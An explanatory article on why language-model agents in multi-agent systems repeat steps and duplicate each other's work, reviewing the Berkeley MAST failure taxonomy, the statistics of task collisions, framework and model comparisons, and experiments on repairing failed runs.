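# Step repetition and duplicated work in multi-agent language-model systems

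## What counts as repeated work among language-model agents

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and generates a continuation. An *agent* is such a model running in a loop, with instructions, a history of what it has done, and tools it can call, such as a search engine or a command line. On each pass, it reads the history, calls a tool and adds the result to the history. The loop ends when the agent judges the task complete. A *multi-agent system* puts several agents on one task and coordinates their work. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write software, now let one agent start others and give them parts of the task.

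Several agents can work at the same time, and each needs to keep only its own part of the job in its history. But agents in a group often repeat work, which costs money because providers charge by the token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The extra tokens go partly to useful work and partly to work the system had already done.

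### A team of three

Suppose a user wants a small program that reads a bank statement and prints how much a household spends on food, rent and so on. The job splits into six subtasks: read the statement file, sort the payments into categories, add up the totals, print a report, write a help page and write the tests. Agent A receives the request, assigns the file reader and the categories to agent B and the totals and the report to agent C, and keeps the help page and the tests.

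A is then the *orchestrator*, the agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. B and C are its *sub-agents*. In Codex, the main agent starts a sub-agent with a message describing its job (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*). The sub-agent works on the same files, keeps its own conversation and reports back when it finishes. Some teams have no orchestrator. For example, three equal agents could choose subtasks from a shared list of six.

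A *trace* is the full record of a run, with every message, tool call and result. Researchers who study repeated work read traces because a finished program seldom shows that two agents wrote the same part of it. Each agent sees much less than the full trace, since its history holds only its own steps and whatever the other agents sent it. A repetition that is obvious to someone reading the trace afterwards may therefore have been invisible to every agent in the run.

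### Four ways to do the same work again

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, list *step repetition* as one of fourteen failure modes and define it as the unnecessary repetition of steps that the process has already completed. This definition applies whether an agent repeats its own step or another agent's. The distinction matters for preventing repetition because the missing information differs between the two cases.

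In the simplest case, one agent repeats its own step. B writes the file reader, tests it, moves on to the categories, and forty tool calls later writes the file reader again. To avoid this, B needed a history of its own work that it could still read and that showed the file reader was done. Information about A or C would not have helped.

B and C might also both start on the categories within the same minute, perhaps because A's instructions were vague or because there is no A. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, two sub-agents investigated the same current supply chains after the lead agent sent out instructions that were too short. A list of finished work cannot prevent this, since neither agent has finished anything when they choose their tasks. To prevent it, one agent must announce what it is about to do (a *claim*), and the other must see the announcement before it starts.

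Another case is when C finishes the totals at ten o'clock and B writes its own version at eleven, possibly overwriting C's file. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases when counting conflicts in small coding teams. Agents that edit one file simultaneously make a concurrent write, and an agent that overwrites a teammate's file from an earlier round makes a rewrite. Both cases are *duplicated work*, meaning that two or more agents do the same subtask. To avoid the rewrite, B would have to know that the totals existed, where they were, and that they worked. C's claim on the subtask would not be enough, because if the claim disappears when C finishes, the subtask looks free again unless a *completion record* marks it as done.

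In another variant, C did report and the report is in B's history, but B proceeds as if it had never arrived. This is *ignored input*, and sending B more information may not fix it.

A *loop* is repetition that continues without progress until something outside the agents stops it, such as a time limit or the user. For example, an agent runs a test that fails, changes a line, runs the test again, sees it fail, changes the line back, and keeps repeating these steps. This can happen even when the agent can see its complete history. To escape the loop, the agent must recognise that its attempts keep ending the same way and have a rule for what to do then, such as trying something else, asking another agent, or giving up.

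Agents can also get stuck in a loop together. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two copies of a model eight targets to collect in ten steps, under the rule that a target counts only if exactly one agent picks it. The agents could not exchange messages. With the model's temperature at zero, the setting that removes randomness from its output, the pair never completed the task. Both agents chose the same target, saw the collision, revised their choices in the same way, and collided again. Naming one agent Leader and the other Follower did not solve the problem, because the names don't specify which agent takes which target.

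### Why agents lose track

A model works only from the text in its context, and each agent has its own context. Mieczkowski and colleagues compare this to a network of computers in which each machine has its own memory and none has access to the state of the whole network. An agent can therefore act on outdated information. For example, agent B lists the project's files at nine, agent C adds the totals at ten, and at eleven B is still working from the nine o'clock list.

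The text is also limited in length. Anthropic's research system truncates the lead agent's history once it passes 200,000 tokens, which is why the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory at the start. If truncation removes the passage in which B finished the file reader, B's history no longer contains any record of one, so writing it is the sensible next step.

Long projects add a further break because they run over many sessions. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic wrote that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of agents write a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run), and every session began in a fresh container with no context. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* recounts that agents spent significant time getting their bearings,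 so Carlini instructed them to keep progress files for whoever came next. Sessions start blank by default, but agents can be given a memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes one, now in public beta, that stores what agents learn as files and carries it from session to session.

Remembering more may not be enough to stop agents from repeating work. When Lyu and colleagues let single agents continue one conversation for many hours on three hard programming tasks, the agents kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement. Sessions that took over the code with an empty conversation made faster early progress in every comparison. The result comes from only three selected tasks, but it suggests that forgetting leads agents to redo finished steps, while a long memory leads them to keep adjusting the same ones.

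### The arithmetic of collisions

How much duplicated work should one expect if agents don't coordinate at all? Let $n$ agents each pick one of $m$ tasks at random, without seeing one another's choice. One agent misses a given task with probability $1-1/m$, and all $n$ of them miss it with probability $(1-1/m)^n$. Adding up over the $m$ tasks, the expected number of distinct tasks that get an agent is

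$$m\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^n\right).$$

For the team of three with six subtasks, the expected number of different subtasks chosen is about 2.5, so the team loses about half of one agent's effort on average. With 16 agents and 20 tasks, the expected number is about 11.2. The other 4.8 agents' efforts, 30% of the total, are duplicates, assuming the tasks are of equal size and a second copy adds nothing. Although there are more tasks than agents, the chance that all 16 choose different tasks is only about 1 in 6,500.

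Having more tasks reduces duplication. With 100 tasks, 16 agents waste about 7% of their effort. Conversely, collisions become more frequent as a project nears its end and fewer tasks remain open. In the game that Yuan and colleagues set, two agents avoid choosing the same target at most 7 times in 8 when there are eight targets, and at most half the time when two are left. Their chance of clearing the board in four steps without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

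An even spread over the tasks is the best case. Yuan and colleagues prove that when agents choose independently from the same distribution, no other distribution gives them a better chance of all choosing different tasks, whatever the model, prompt or temperature. Any shared preference for one task also lowers the expected number of distinct tasks. If each of the 16 agents picks one particular task half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other 19, that number drops from 11.2 to 7.6, and over half the effort is wasted. If all of them pick the same task, 15 of the 16 efforts are wasted.

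It therefore matters how strongly copies of one model favor the same choices. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 16 models and 301 people with open questions such as "name a city". Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When the instructions promised a reward only if the two answers differed, agreement fell to 27% for the models and 4% for the people. Agents that chose evenly among $k$ options would agree $1/k$ of the time, so 27% is roughly what an even choice among four options would produce, even though a question like "name a city" has far more than four possible answers.

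Agreement varied widely around the average. When the task was to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Gemma3-27B agreed 93% of the time. Models that reason at length before answering were better at differing, and most newer agents do this, so the 2025 figures may overstate the problem today. Pairing two different models brought agreement down to 9%. Telling a model that it faced a copy of itself made little difference on average. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which has copies of one model play simple games against each other, reaches a similar conclusion. Knowing that the other player is a copy gives neither a reason to be the one that yields, and can push both towards the same rule of thumb.

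The tendency to make the same choices seems to persist when agents write software, though that task is very different from naming cities. Working agents accumulate different histories, which should make their choices diverge, and most can leave messages or read a task list. Carlini, who used no orchestrator, still found that agents usually picked up the "next most obvious" problem, and at one stage all sixteen were stuck on the same bug.

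### Repetition on purpose

Some repetition is deliberate. The clearest case is the retry, as when a web search fails because a server is down and the agent runs it again. Anthropic's research system has retry logic for such failures, along with regular checkpoints so that an agent can resume where it stopped. A retry makes sense if something has changed since the last attempt, or might have. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that didn't meet this condition. Claude Code relaunched stalled sub-agents with the same brief and none of their predecessors' findings, and each replacement reread the source code and repeated the same probes. After four such attempts, the run reached its deadline without the main program file.

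Engineers also duplicate work to guard against delays. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite MapReduce, a method for spreading computation over many machines. It gives a late-running task to several machines and uses whichever result comes first. Most of this work is discarded, as the designers expected.

Another kind of repetition is several attempts at one problem, from which an agent keeps the best. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, Codex had to rebuild the environment of a programming game called Halite. The main agent and a sub-agent each wrote a full replacement, and the main agent combined the sub-agent's handling of the map with its own handling of the game's messages. The combined program passed 292 of 391 tests, while Codex working without sub-agents produced a program that did not build and passed none. An independent check is similar. In another case they examined, a sub-agent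 probed the original software separately and found the correct rule for naming the columns of a data file. With that correction, the program passed every test.

In all these cases, some step uses the second result, whether or not that step was planned: it compares the two results, chooses between them, or falls back on the second when the first fails. If B and C both write the category sorter and A compares the two versions, A can choose the better one, but if C's version silently overwrites B's, the user has paid twice for one sorter. The two traces might look identical up to the last few lines.

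Deliberate repetition is also less useful when the agents are similar copies, because a second attempt helps only to the extent that its result might differ. Ballestero and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models tend to agree even when they are wrong. Two copies that approve the same faulty sorter therefore provide less assurance than two independent checks would.

Matching commands is an unreliable way to count repetition. An agent that runs the same tests after each of twenty edits issues the same command twenty times, but each run is a new step because the code has changed. A program that searched a trace for identical commands would wrongly report nineteen repetitions, and it would miss B rewriting C's totals in different words. Cemri and colleagues include the word "unnecessary" in their definition, so whoever labels a trace has to decide whether the agents needed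 to repeat the step.

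## The Berkeley taxonomy: step repetition in 1,642 recorded runs

In early 2025, teams of agents often did little better than a single agent on standard tests. Cemri and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know why. They collected traces from existing multi-agent systems, listed the ways runs went wrong, and counted how often each one occurred. The list is now called MAST, for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, covers 151 traces from five systems, and the October 2025 revision covers 1,642 traces from seven.

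All of these runs used models released between 2023 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rates are not a reliable guide to current systems. Researchers still use the categories, and people still misread the percentages.

### Fourteen ways for a run to fail

The systems organise their agents quite differently. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents playing a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer and a reviewer, who work through design, coding and quality control in turn. MetaGPT also imitates a software company, but it works more like an assembly line, with each role following a written procedure. In HyperAgent, a planner directs one agent that finds the relevant code, one that edits it and one that runs it. AppWorld has a central supervisor and one agent for each service, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a toolkit for building agents,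 which the Berkeley group first used for a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems. The October revision adds OpenManus and Magentic-One, both general-purpose systems.

Cemri and colleagues built their taxonomy from recorded traces rather than a fixed list of failures. Six annotators read about 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and attached their own short labels to whatever seemed to go wrong, a method social scientists call open coding. They compared new labels with old ones and continued until they found nothing new in further traces. Then they grouped the labels into failure modes.

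The next question was whether different people would apply the modes in the same way. Cohen's kappa measures this. If $p_o$ is the fraction of judgements on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the fraction on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Three annotators independently labelled five traces and reached a kappa of only 0.24. They rewrote the definitions, splitting some modes, merging others and deleting a few, and then labelled five new traces, this time with a kappa of 0.92. A third set of five gave 0.84. The 0.88 in the paper's abstract is the average of the last two rounds. It shows that three people who had worked out the definitions together could apply them consistently to ten traces. Whether an outsider with only the written definitions would do as well is a separate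 matter, and the 0.24 gives some reason for doubt.

The rewriting also changed what counts as repetition. An earlier draft of the list, still visible in the March paper's diagram of the method, had separate entries for "inefficient sequential execution" and "disruptive backtracking", but neither is among the final fourteen. The group also left out text repetition, in which a model gets stuck writing the same words, because this can happen in a single call and has nothing to do with teams.

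Five of the fourteen modes relate to repeated work. Cemri and colleagues reported these percentages in the two versions of their paper.

| Failure mode | Meaning | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo steps that the process has completed | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise that it is time to stop, and carry on | 6.5% | 12.4% |
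| Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out of the context, and the agents fall back to an earlier state | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Conversation reset | The dialogue starts again without good reason, and may lose its progress | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what a teammate has reported or advised | 4.7% | 1.9% |

Step repetition ranked third in March and first in October. The October figures come from a different and much larger mix of systems, models and tasks, and a failure's share can also rise because another failure became rarer. The change in rank therefore does not mean that agents got worse.

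Adding the five rows together would not give a total for "repeated work", because one incident can be counted in more than one row. If a truncated history makes an agent write the file reader twice, an annotator can mark both the loss of history and the repetition. A loop can also get two labels, one for repeating the step and one for failing to stop.

### Where repetition sits in the taxonomy

The fourteen modes fall into three categories. In the October revision, system design accounts for 44.2% of the total, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and task verification for 23.5%. Cemri and colleagues put step repetition under system design, along with loss of history and failure to stop. Conversation resets and ignored input count as misalignment between agents.

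The placement makes sense in terms of who could fix the problem, because the person who builds the system decides how much history an agent keeps and when a run ends. But it can mislead a reader who wants to know how much trouble comes from poor coordination. If that reader takes the 32.3% for misalignment as the answer, they will leave out every case in which one agent redid what another had finished.

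A case from the March paper shows how arbitrary the border can be. ChatDev had to write a Wordle-like word-guessing game. The programmer agent talked to the technology chief, the creative chief and other roles over seven cycles but never updated its initial code. The finished game worked but had only five words. Cemri and colleagues give this as an example of misalignment between agents, though most people would call seven rounds of fruitless discussion repetitive.

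A more serious limitation is that the step-repetition label does not record whether an agent repeated its own step or a teammate's. The two problems need different remedies, and MAST does not show how much of the 15.7% belongs to each. Probably few of these repetitions involve two agents starting the same subtask at the same time, because agents in systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT mostly take turns.

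### An annotator that is itself a language model

The 1,642 traces were too many and too long for people to read carefully, so the group used o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, for most of the labelling. Using the fourteen definitions in its prompt, o1 labelled each failure as present or absent in each trace. With only the definitions, it did not agree very well with the human labels (kappa 0.58). Adding worked examples of the failures raised kappa to 0.77, with 94% accuracy, 0.83 precision and 0.77 recall.

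The 94% accuracy makes o1 look better than it was, because failures were rare. Recall of 0.77 means that o1 missed almost a quarter of the failures that people had marked, and precision of 0.83 means that people had not marked about a sixth of those it reported. Since these errors made up only 6% of all judgements, the figures imply that people had answered "present" in only about 16% of cases. An annotator that always answered "absent" would thus have been right about 84% of the time. The kappa of 0.77 is more informative than the accuracy because it corrects for agreement expected by chance.

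Cemri and colleagues checked o1 against people on only ten traces. This gives 140 judgements across the fourteen modes, but only ten about step repetition. The test could show that o1 was reasonably good overall, but hardly anything about how well it judged step repetition. Repetition may be among the harder modes to judge, since the annotator has to decide whether each repeat was necessary.

After the test, o1 labelled the rest of the collection, so the March shares are based mostly on a language model's judgements, and the October shares almost entirely. Labelling errors would affect comparisons between systems less than estimates of an exact rate, provided o1 makes the same mistakes on every system.

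Recalculated rates may also depend on which copy of the data is used. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a listing of the data for evaluation research, contains 1,242 labelled traces, 400 fewer than the full set. The number missing matches the size of a group of runs on openly available models, which contain a great deal of repetition.

### What 15.7% is a percentage of

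The October figure of 15.7% is the share of all failure labels that are for step repetition, not the share of runs in which agents repeated steps. The fourteen shares add up to about 100%, which could hardly happen if each were a share of runs, because a single run can fail in several ways. *MAD*, the dataset the Berkeley group released, has a yes-or-no label for each failure mode in every trace. One ChatDev run in it is marked yes for at least nine of the fourteen modes, including step repetition, while the next run in the file is marked yes for none in the first two categories.

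The caption in the March paper added to the confusion by describing the percentages as how often each mode "appeared in our analysis of 151 traces". But those fourteen percentages also add up to 100%. The smallest total that would produce all of them from whole-number counts is 382 labels, of which 44 would be for step repetition. If each run could get the label only once, agents repeated steps in 44 of 151 runs, or 29%, although the published share of labels is 11.5%.

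To get from one kind of percentage to the other, multiply by the average number of labels per run:

$$\frac{\text{runs with repetition}}{\text{all runs}} = \frac{\text{repetition labels}}{\text{all labels}} \times \frac{\text{all labels}}{\text{all runs}}.$$

In the October revision, Cemri and colleagues give counts for the 400 runs with open models, so this can be checked there. Those runs have 1,887 labels, an average of 4.7 each. Step repetition accounts for 327 of the labels (17%) but occurs in 327 of the 400 runs (82%). Mistaking its share of labels for the share of runs affected would understate the problem almost fivefold.

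Those 327 runs alone are about 20% of the full collection of 1,642. The true proportion of runs with repetition is surely higher, since agents also repeated steps among the other 1,242 runs.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that carry out investigations, repeats the wrong reading. It applies the Berkeley categories to its own runs and lists prevalence rates "across our trajectories" of 15.7% for step repetition, 11.8% for disobeying the task specification, and 1.9% for ignored input. These rates match the Berkeley shares to the decimal, and new agents on new tasks would not reproduce them by accident. The study also has its own counts, discussed below.

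### Two frameworks and two models

The counts for the 400 runs can also be used to compare the effects of the model and the framework, the program that gives agents their roles and passes messages between them. The group ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on programming tasks with two open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's CodeLlama. CodeLlama, from 2023, is the older and weaker model. Each combination had 100 runs, and the table shows how many of those o1 found to contain step repetition.

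| Framework | Qwen | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 96 | 97 |
| MetaGPT | 35 | 99 |

With CodeLlama, almost every run contained step repetition in both ChatDev and MetaGPT. With Qwen, the share of runs labeled with step repetition was about 60 percentage points lower in MetaGPT than in ChatDev. Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen, the better model, greatly reduced repetition in MetaGPT but did not reduce it in ChatDev.

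So whether repetition comes from the model or the framework depends on the system. A weak model apparently repeats itself in any framework. A stronger model can avoid repetition, but only if the framework allows it. One possible explanation is that ChatDev sends its agents through a series of conversations between roles, which may repeat earlier work however capable the agents are, while MetaGPT's agents pass on a product and move to the next stage. The counts fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the two frameworks differ in many other ways.

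A yes-or-no label treats a run with one needless step the same as a run with fifty. Qwen may well have repeated far fewer steps than CodeLlama in ChatDev, but the figures of 96 and 97 would not show it. The ten traces used to check o1 also did not come from these open models, so o1's error rate on their runs may be different.

Among the other frameworks, Cemri and colleagues report that OpenManus and HyperAgent tended to repeat steps, and that HyperAgent also often approved wrong results. AppWorld had more trouble with runs that ended too early. They suspect this is because AppWorld has a supervisor in the middle and no fixed sequence of work, which makes it less obvious when the job is finished. These findings deserve less confidence than the table above because there were only 30 runs each for HyperAgent, OpenManus and AppWorld, compared with almost 600 for AG2. The frameworks also worked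 on different tasks. HyperAgent, for example, had to repair bugs in real software, where looking at the same file several times is often part of the job.

This imbalance also affects the overall shares. Over a third of the 1,642 runs come from AG2, and nearly half come from ChatDev and MetaGPT. The 15.7% figure describes that mixture. A collection with more HyperAgent runs and fewer AG2 runs would probably have produced a different figure, even if the agents had behaved the same way.

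### Attempts to repair ChatDev and AG2

The group then tried some obvious fixes for these failures. They kept the same models and changed either the instructions or the arrangement of the agents.

Cemri and colleagues noticed that ChatDev's chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive agent before they had covered all the requirements. They rewrote the role descriptions so that only the more senior agent could end a conversation, and told the reviewing agents to look for unusual cases specific to the task. The success rate on 32 small programming tasks, such as a two-player chess game, rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

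The second repair was more fundamental. The group changed ChatDev's normally one-way sequence of phases into a cycle, in which work goes back for revision until the technology chief confirms that the programmer has dealt with every review. Success rose to 40.6%. The cycle could repeat forever if the technology chief never gave that confirmation, so the group set a maximum number of rounds. This limit is crude, but it doesn't depend on any agent detecting that the team has stopped making progress.

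ChatDev succeeded on 8 of 32 whole programs at the start, 11 with better instructions and 13 with the cycle. The gain of five is encouraging but too small to exclude luck. Even if the new version solved everything the old one had solved and five more, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about one time in sixteen. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems from OpenAI, the same repairs raised the success rate only slightly, from 89.6% to 90.3% with better instructions and 91.5% with the cycle. ChatDev had less room to improve there because it already solved nine problems in ten.

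In the larger AG2 experiment, a student agent and an assistant that could run Python code worked together on 200 school mathematics problems from a collection of problems reworded to catch careless solvers. One repair gave the agents clearer instructions with a section on checking the answer. The other replaced the pair with a team of three (a problem solver, a coder and a verifier) and let only the verifier end the conversation. The group ran every version six times.

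| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better instructions | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Team of three | 85.50% | 88.83% |

Better instructions added about five percentage points with either model. The team of three agents added almost as much with GPT-4o but less than one point with GPT-4, and the GPT-4 gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.4).

These results are success rates, and a higher success rate does not by itself mean fewer repeated steps. In ChatDev, the successful repair was to have agents go back over their work. The 40.6% alone is therefore not a good reason to adopt the cycle as a way to reduce repetition. The cycle may still be the right choice for someone who cares about the finished program and has tokens to spare.

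### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not eliminate the failures on their list. They draw on organisational research, particularly Charles Perrow's argument that a flawed structure can lead highly competent people into disaster. If this applies to agents, builders who wait for the next model will keep having the same problems until somebody changes the design.

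Some of the Berkeley data fits the view that system design matters more than the choice of model. In AG2, moving the original pair of agents from GPT-4 to the newer GPT-4o changed nothing, while better instructions raised the score by five points. In ChatDev, Qwen repeated steps in as many runs as CodeLlama. To the extent that the repairs worked, they did so without a change of model.

But the repairs show only that design matters with a given model, which is a weaker claim than the conjecture. The group had no much better model with which to test whether the failures would remain. Some of the data suggests that better models reduce them. Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen in MetaGPT cut the runs with repetition from 99 to 35, a far larger effect than any the group achieved by redesign. The team of three in AG2 also helped only with the newer model. If good design works only with a good enough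 model, then better models account for part of the improvement that the conjecture attributes to design.

Developers' issue reports provide a different kind of evidence. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts these reports and finds that orchestration and execution make up the largest group, at 22.0%. Memory and state tracking come second at 14.7%, and the most common complaints in that group are lost context and inconsistent state. Both groups concern the program around the model, which supports the Berkeley view. However, the source is biased toward such problems, because developers open an issue when they think a project's maintainers can fix something, and the maintainers of an orchestration program cannot fix the model. Of 128 issues that remained unsolved, 27 involved difficulty in reproducing the fault.

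The most direct test would be to count the same failures in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* does this on a modest scale, using its own counts rather than borrowed percentages. Step repetition had not disappeared in the models available in January 2026, and it was still the most common failure for every model in the study. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had 86 instances, while Google's Gemini-3-Flash had 36, less than half as many. That difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that the choice of model is secondary. Gemini-3-Flash is no longer among Google's newest models, so the counts don't show how far repetition has declined since. They also include many runs in which the agents repeated steps and still succeeded.

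## Whether repeating a step makes a run fail

Step repetition is the most frequent failure on the Berkeley list, but it may do little harm. Suppose agent B reads the bank statement, sorts the payments, and then needlessly reads the statement again. The second reading uses a few thousand tokens, and B's program still works. An annotator could fairly label that run with step repetition. To learn whether such repeats make runs fail, researchers have to compare failed runs with successful ones or, better, remove the repeat from a run and see whether the outcome changes.

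### Sixty runs with known outcomes

Cemri and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. They withheld the outcomes from the model that annotated the runs, which might otherwise have labeled more faults in the failed ones. In ChatDev, step repetition occurred in 20% of successful runs and 20% of failed runs. In MetaGPT, it occurred in 16.7% of successful runs and 22.2% of failed runs.

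These percentages imply small samples of about 10 successful and 20 failed runs for ChatDev, and 12 successful and 18 failed runs for MetaGPT. Each framework's total is 30, which matches the number of its runs in the set whose outcomes people had checked. The table shows these implied counts.

| Label | Framework | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | ChatDev | 2 of 10 | 4 of 20 |
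| Step repetition | MetaGPT | 2 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | ChatDev | 0 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | MetaGPT | 0 of 12 | 2 of 18 |

Of the 12 runs with step repetition, 8 failed (67%), compared with 30 of the 48 runs without it (63%). These rates are almost the same, but 60 runs are too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The annotator's mistakes would also tend to hide a real difference.

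The label "unaware of termination conditions" appears in only four runs, all of which failed. Cemri and colleagues conclude that this fault is very likely to make a task fail, but if the label were unrelated to the outcome, all four runs would still be among the 38 failures about 15% of the time.

Even a reliable association between repeated steps and failed runs would not show that repetition causes failure. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, looked for patterns in 385 faults from agent software. One of their example rules links execution loops to an incorrect termination condition, and they caution that such rules do not establish causality. If a programmer wrote the termination condition incorrectly, the loop is a symptom of that mistake, and the remedy is to correct the condition.

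### One agent investigating an outage

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* makes a larger comparison, applying MAST's labels to runs with Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In each run, an agent receives stored alerts, logs and measurements from a failure in cloud software, and has to name the component that caused the failure and explain how it spread. The study covers 35 incidents, with three attempts at each.

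MAST describes failures in teams, but here one agent plans the investigation and calls all the tools, so any step it repeats is its own. The results therefore don't directly apply to agents that redo a teammate's work.

Step repetition was more common in Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs (71%) than in its failed ones (59%), even though a comparison between models might suggest that repetition leads to failure. Gemini had less than half as many instances of it as GPT-OSS-120B and was much better at finding the cause. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, confirm that Gemini's failed runs had less repetition and also report repetition in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs.

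Sebin and colleagues had 100 runs with Gemini and 105 with each of the other models. Based on the percentages, at least 59 of the 100 Gemini runs would have the label, but the earlier count was 36, so the count and the percentages can't describe the same runs. It is safer not to combine the two sets of figures.

The 12-point gap is also weak evidence that repetition helps. Gemini's mean recall, the average share of true causes it found, was 75.5%, which suggests that only about 25 runs failed. With so few failures, the gap could easily be due to chance. It is more certain that most of the successful runs contained repetition. Incorrect verification, in which an agent wrongly confirms its own answer, showed a much larger gap. It occurred in 66% of Gemini's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. Part of that gap probably comes from the definition, because an agent that submits a wrong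 diagnosis has usually failed to check it properly.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* suggests that some of the repetition in successful runs may be a natural part of exploration. Sebin and colleagues think that Gemini sometimes fails because it does not iterate enough. They give the example of an agent that queries the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. This makes sense on a live system, but in a stored copy of an incident the repeated query returns the same numbers.

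The tool calls also give less support to the exploration theory. With GPT-OSS-120B, about 12% of calls duplicated an earlier one, and in the vast majority of cases the agent was repeating a call that had failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports no sign that agents were productively re-analyzing old data in light of new evidence. Both findings could still be right, because the step-repetition label covers more than identical calls. An agent that returns to a suspect service with a slightly different query might get the label without adding to the 12%.

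Run length may also explain some of the pattern. A longer run gives an agent more chances to repeat itself, and an agent that keeps investigating may also be more likely to find the cause. Repetition would then be more common in successful runs without contributing to their success. Run length differed between models, with Gemini reading an average of 5.4 million tokens per run, over twenty times as many as GPT-OSS-120B.

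### Going back with new evidence

In one experiment from the same study, revisiting earlier work did help, though the experiment was not designed to test repetition. The study proposes replacing the free-running agent with a system called EoG (Explanations over Graphs). An ordinary program decides which component to examine next, and the language model judges whether that component is healthy, a symptom, or the origin of the trouble. When a judgement changes, the program notifies the neighbouring components and puts them back on the list of components to examine.

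In the study's example, a database runs out of memory, and the model first identifies it as the origin of the problem. When the model checks the database again, it sees that incoming requests had risen and relabels the database as a symptom. It then traces the requests back through the services that sent them and finds that a flash sale had overloaded the whole chain.

Removing the notifications and return visits lowered recall from 88.6% to 74.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 94.3% to 85.7% with Gemini-3-Flash. The study counted a cause as found only if the system found it in at least two of its three runs.

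EoG also limits these return visits. The model may judge each component at most five times by default, with at least two other examinations in between.

### The same page twice

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of repetition that made no progress. A system running on AG2 had to identify the writer Stephen King's hometown, find the nearest national park, and work out the travel time between them. It fetched King's Wikipedia page and then asked Wikipedia for the page's map coordinates, but the reply contained none. The system fetched the same page again, received a document of the same length, and ended the run with another request for the page. It never looked up the coordinates of a town, which it needed for the next step.

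Every request in this run succeeded, so a monitor that checked only for errors would have flagged nothing. But the second fetch may not have caused the failure, because the system was already stuck when it made that request. Blocking the request would not have given it a different step to take.

The example comes from a collection of 600 runs, 536 of which failed. AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One each attempted 200 web tasks using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Three people independently labelled every failure, and a fourth decided the final labels. One of their four categories, "repeated or stalled progress", combines two MAST categories, step repetition and failure to recognise when to stop. A repeat counts only if the trace has already shown that the current plan cannot succeed. One justified retry does not count, nor does a retry with new parameters or evidence.

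Even with this rule, the annotators often disagreed about repetition. A multi-annotator version of kappa was 0.37 for the repetition category, compared with about 0.7 for each of the others. The fourth annotator added the label to 86 runs in which none of the first three had used it. In the final version, 288 of the 536 failures (54%) contained repeated or stalled progress, but it was the primary label in only 69 (13%). The primary label marks the symptom that gives the best-supported reason to intervene, so in about three-quarters of the failures with repetition, the annotators thought another symptom gave a better reason.

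### Changing one step or starting again

Luan and colleagues also tested ways to repair the failed runs. They built a tool that records every response from the model and the other tools. To repair a run, it restarts the system and replays the recorded responses up to a chosen step. It then adds an instruction at that step, and the run continues live.

Luan and colleagues use fixed rules and a language model to choose the step at which to add an instruction. For repetition, the rules flag an action or web address that matches an earlier one, or a retry with nothing new. The instruction describes the symptom and the evidence for it, and tells the model to reconsider. They compared this method with full restarts and with changes at other steps.

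| Method | Attempts allowed | Failed runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Start again with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay, then change a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay, then change the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay, then change the suspicious step | 1 | 20.2% |

One change at the suspicious step repaired 108 runs, while up to three fresh starts repaired 37. About four-fifths of the runs still failed. The random and last steps used for comparison received only a general instruction to check the work, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from choosing the right step and how much from better advice.

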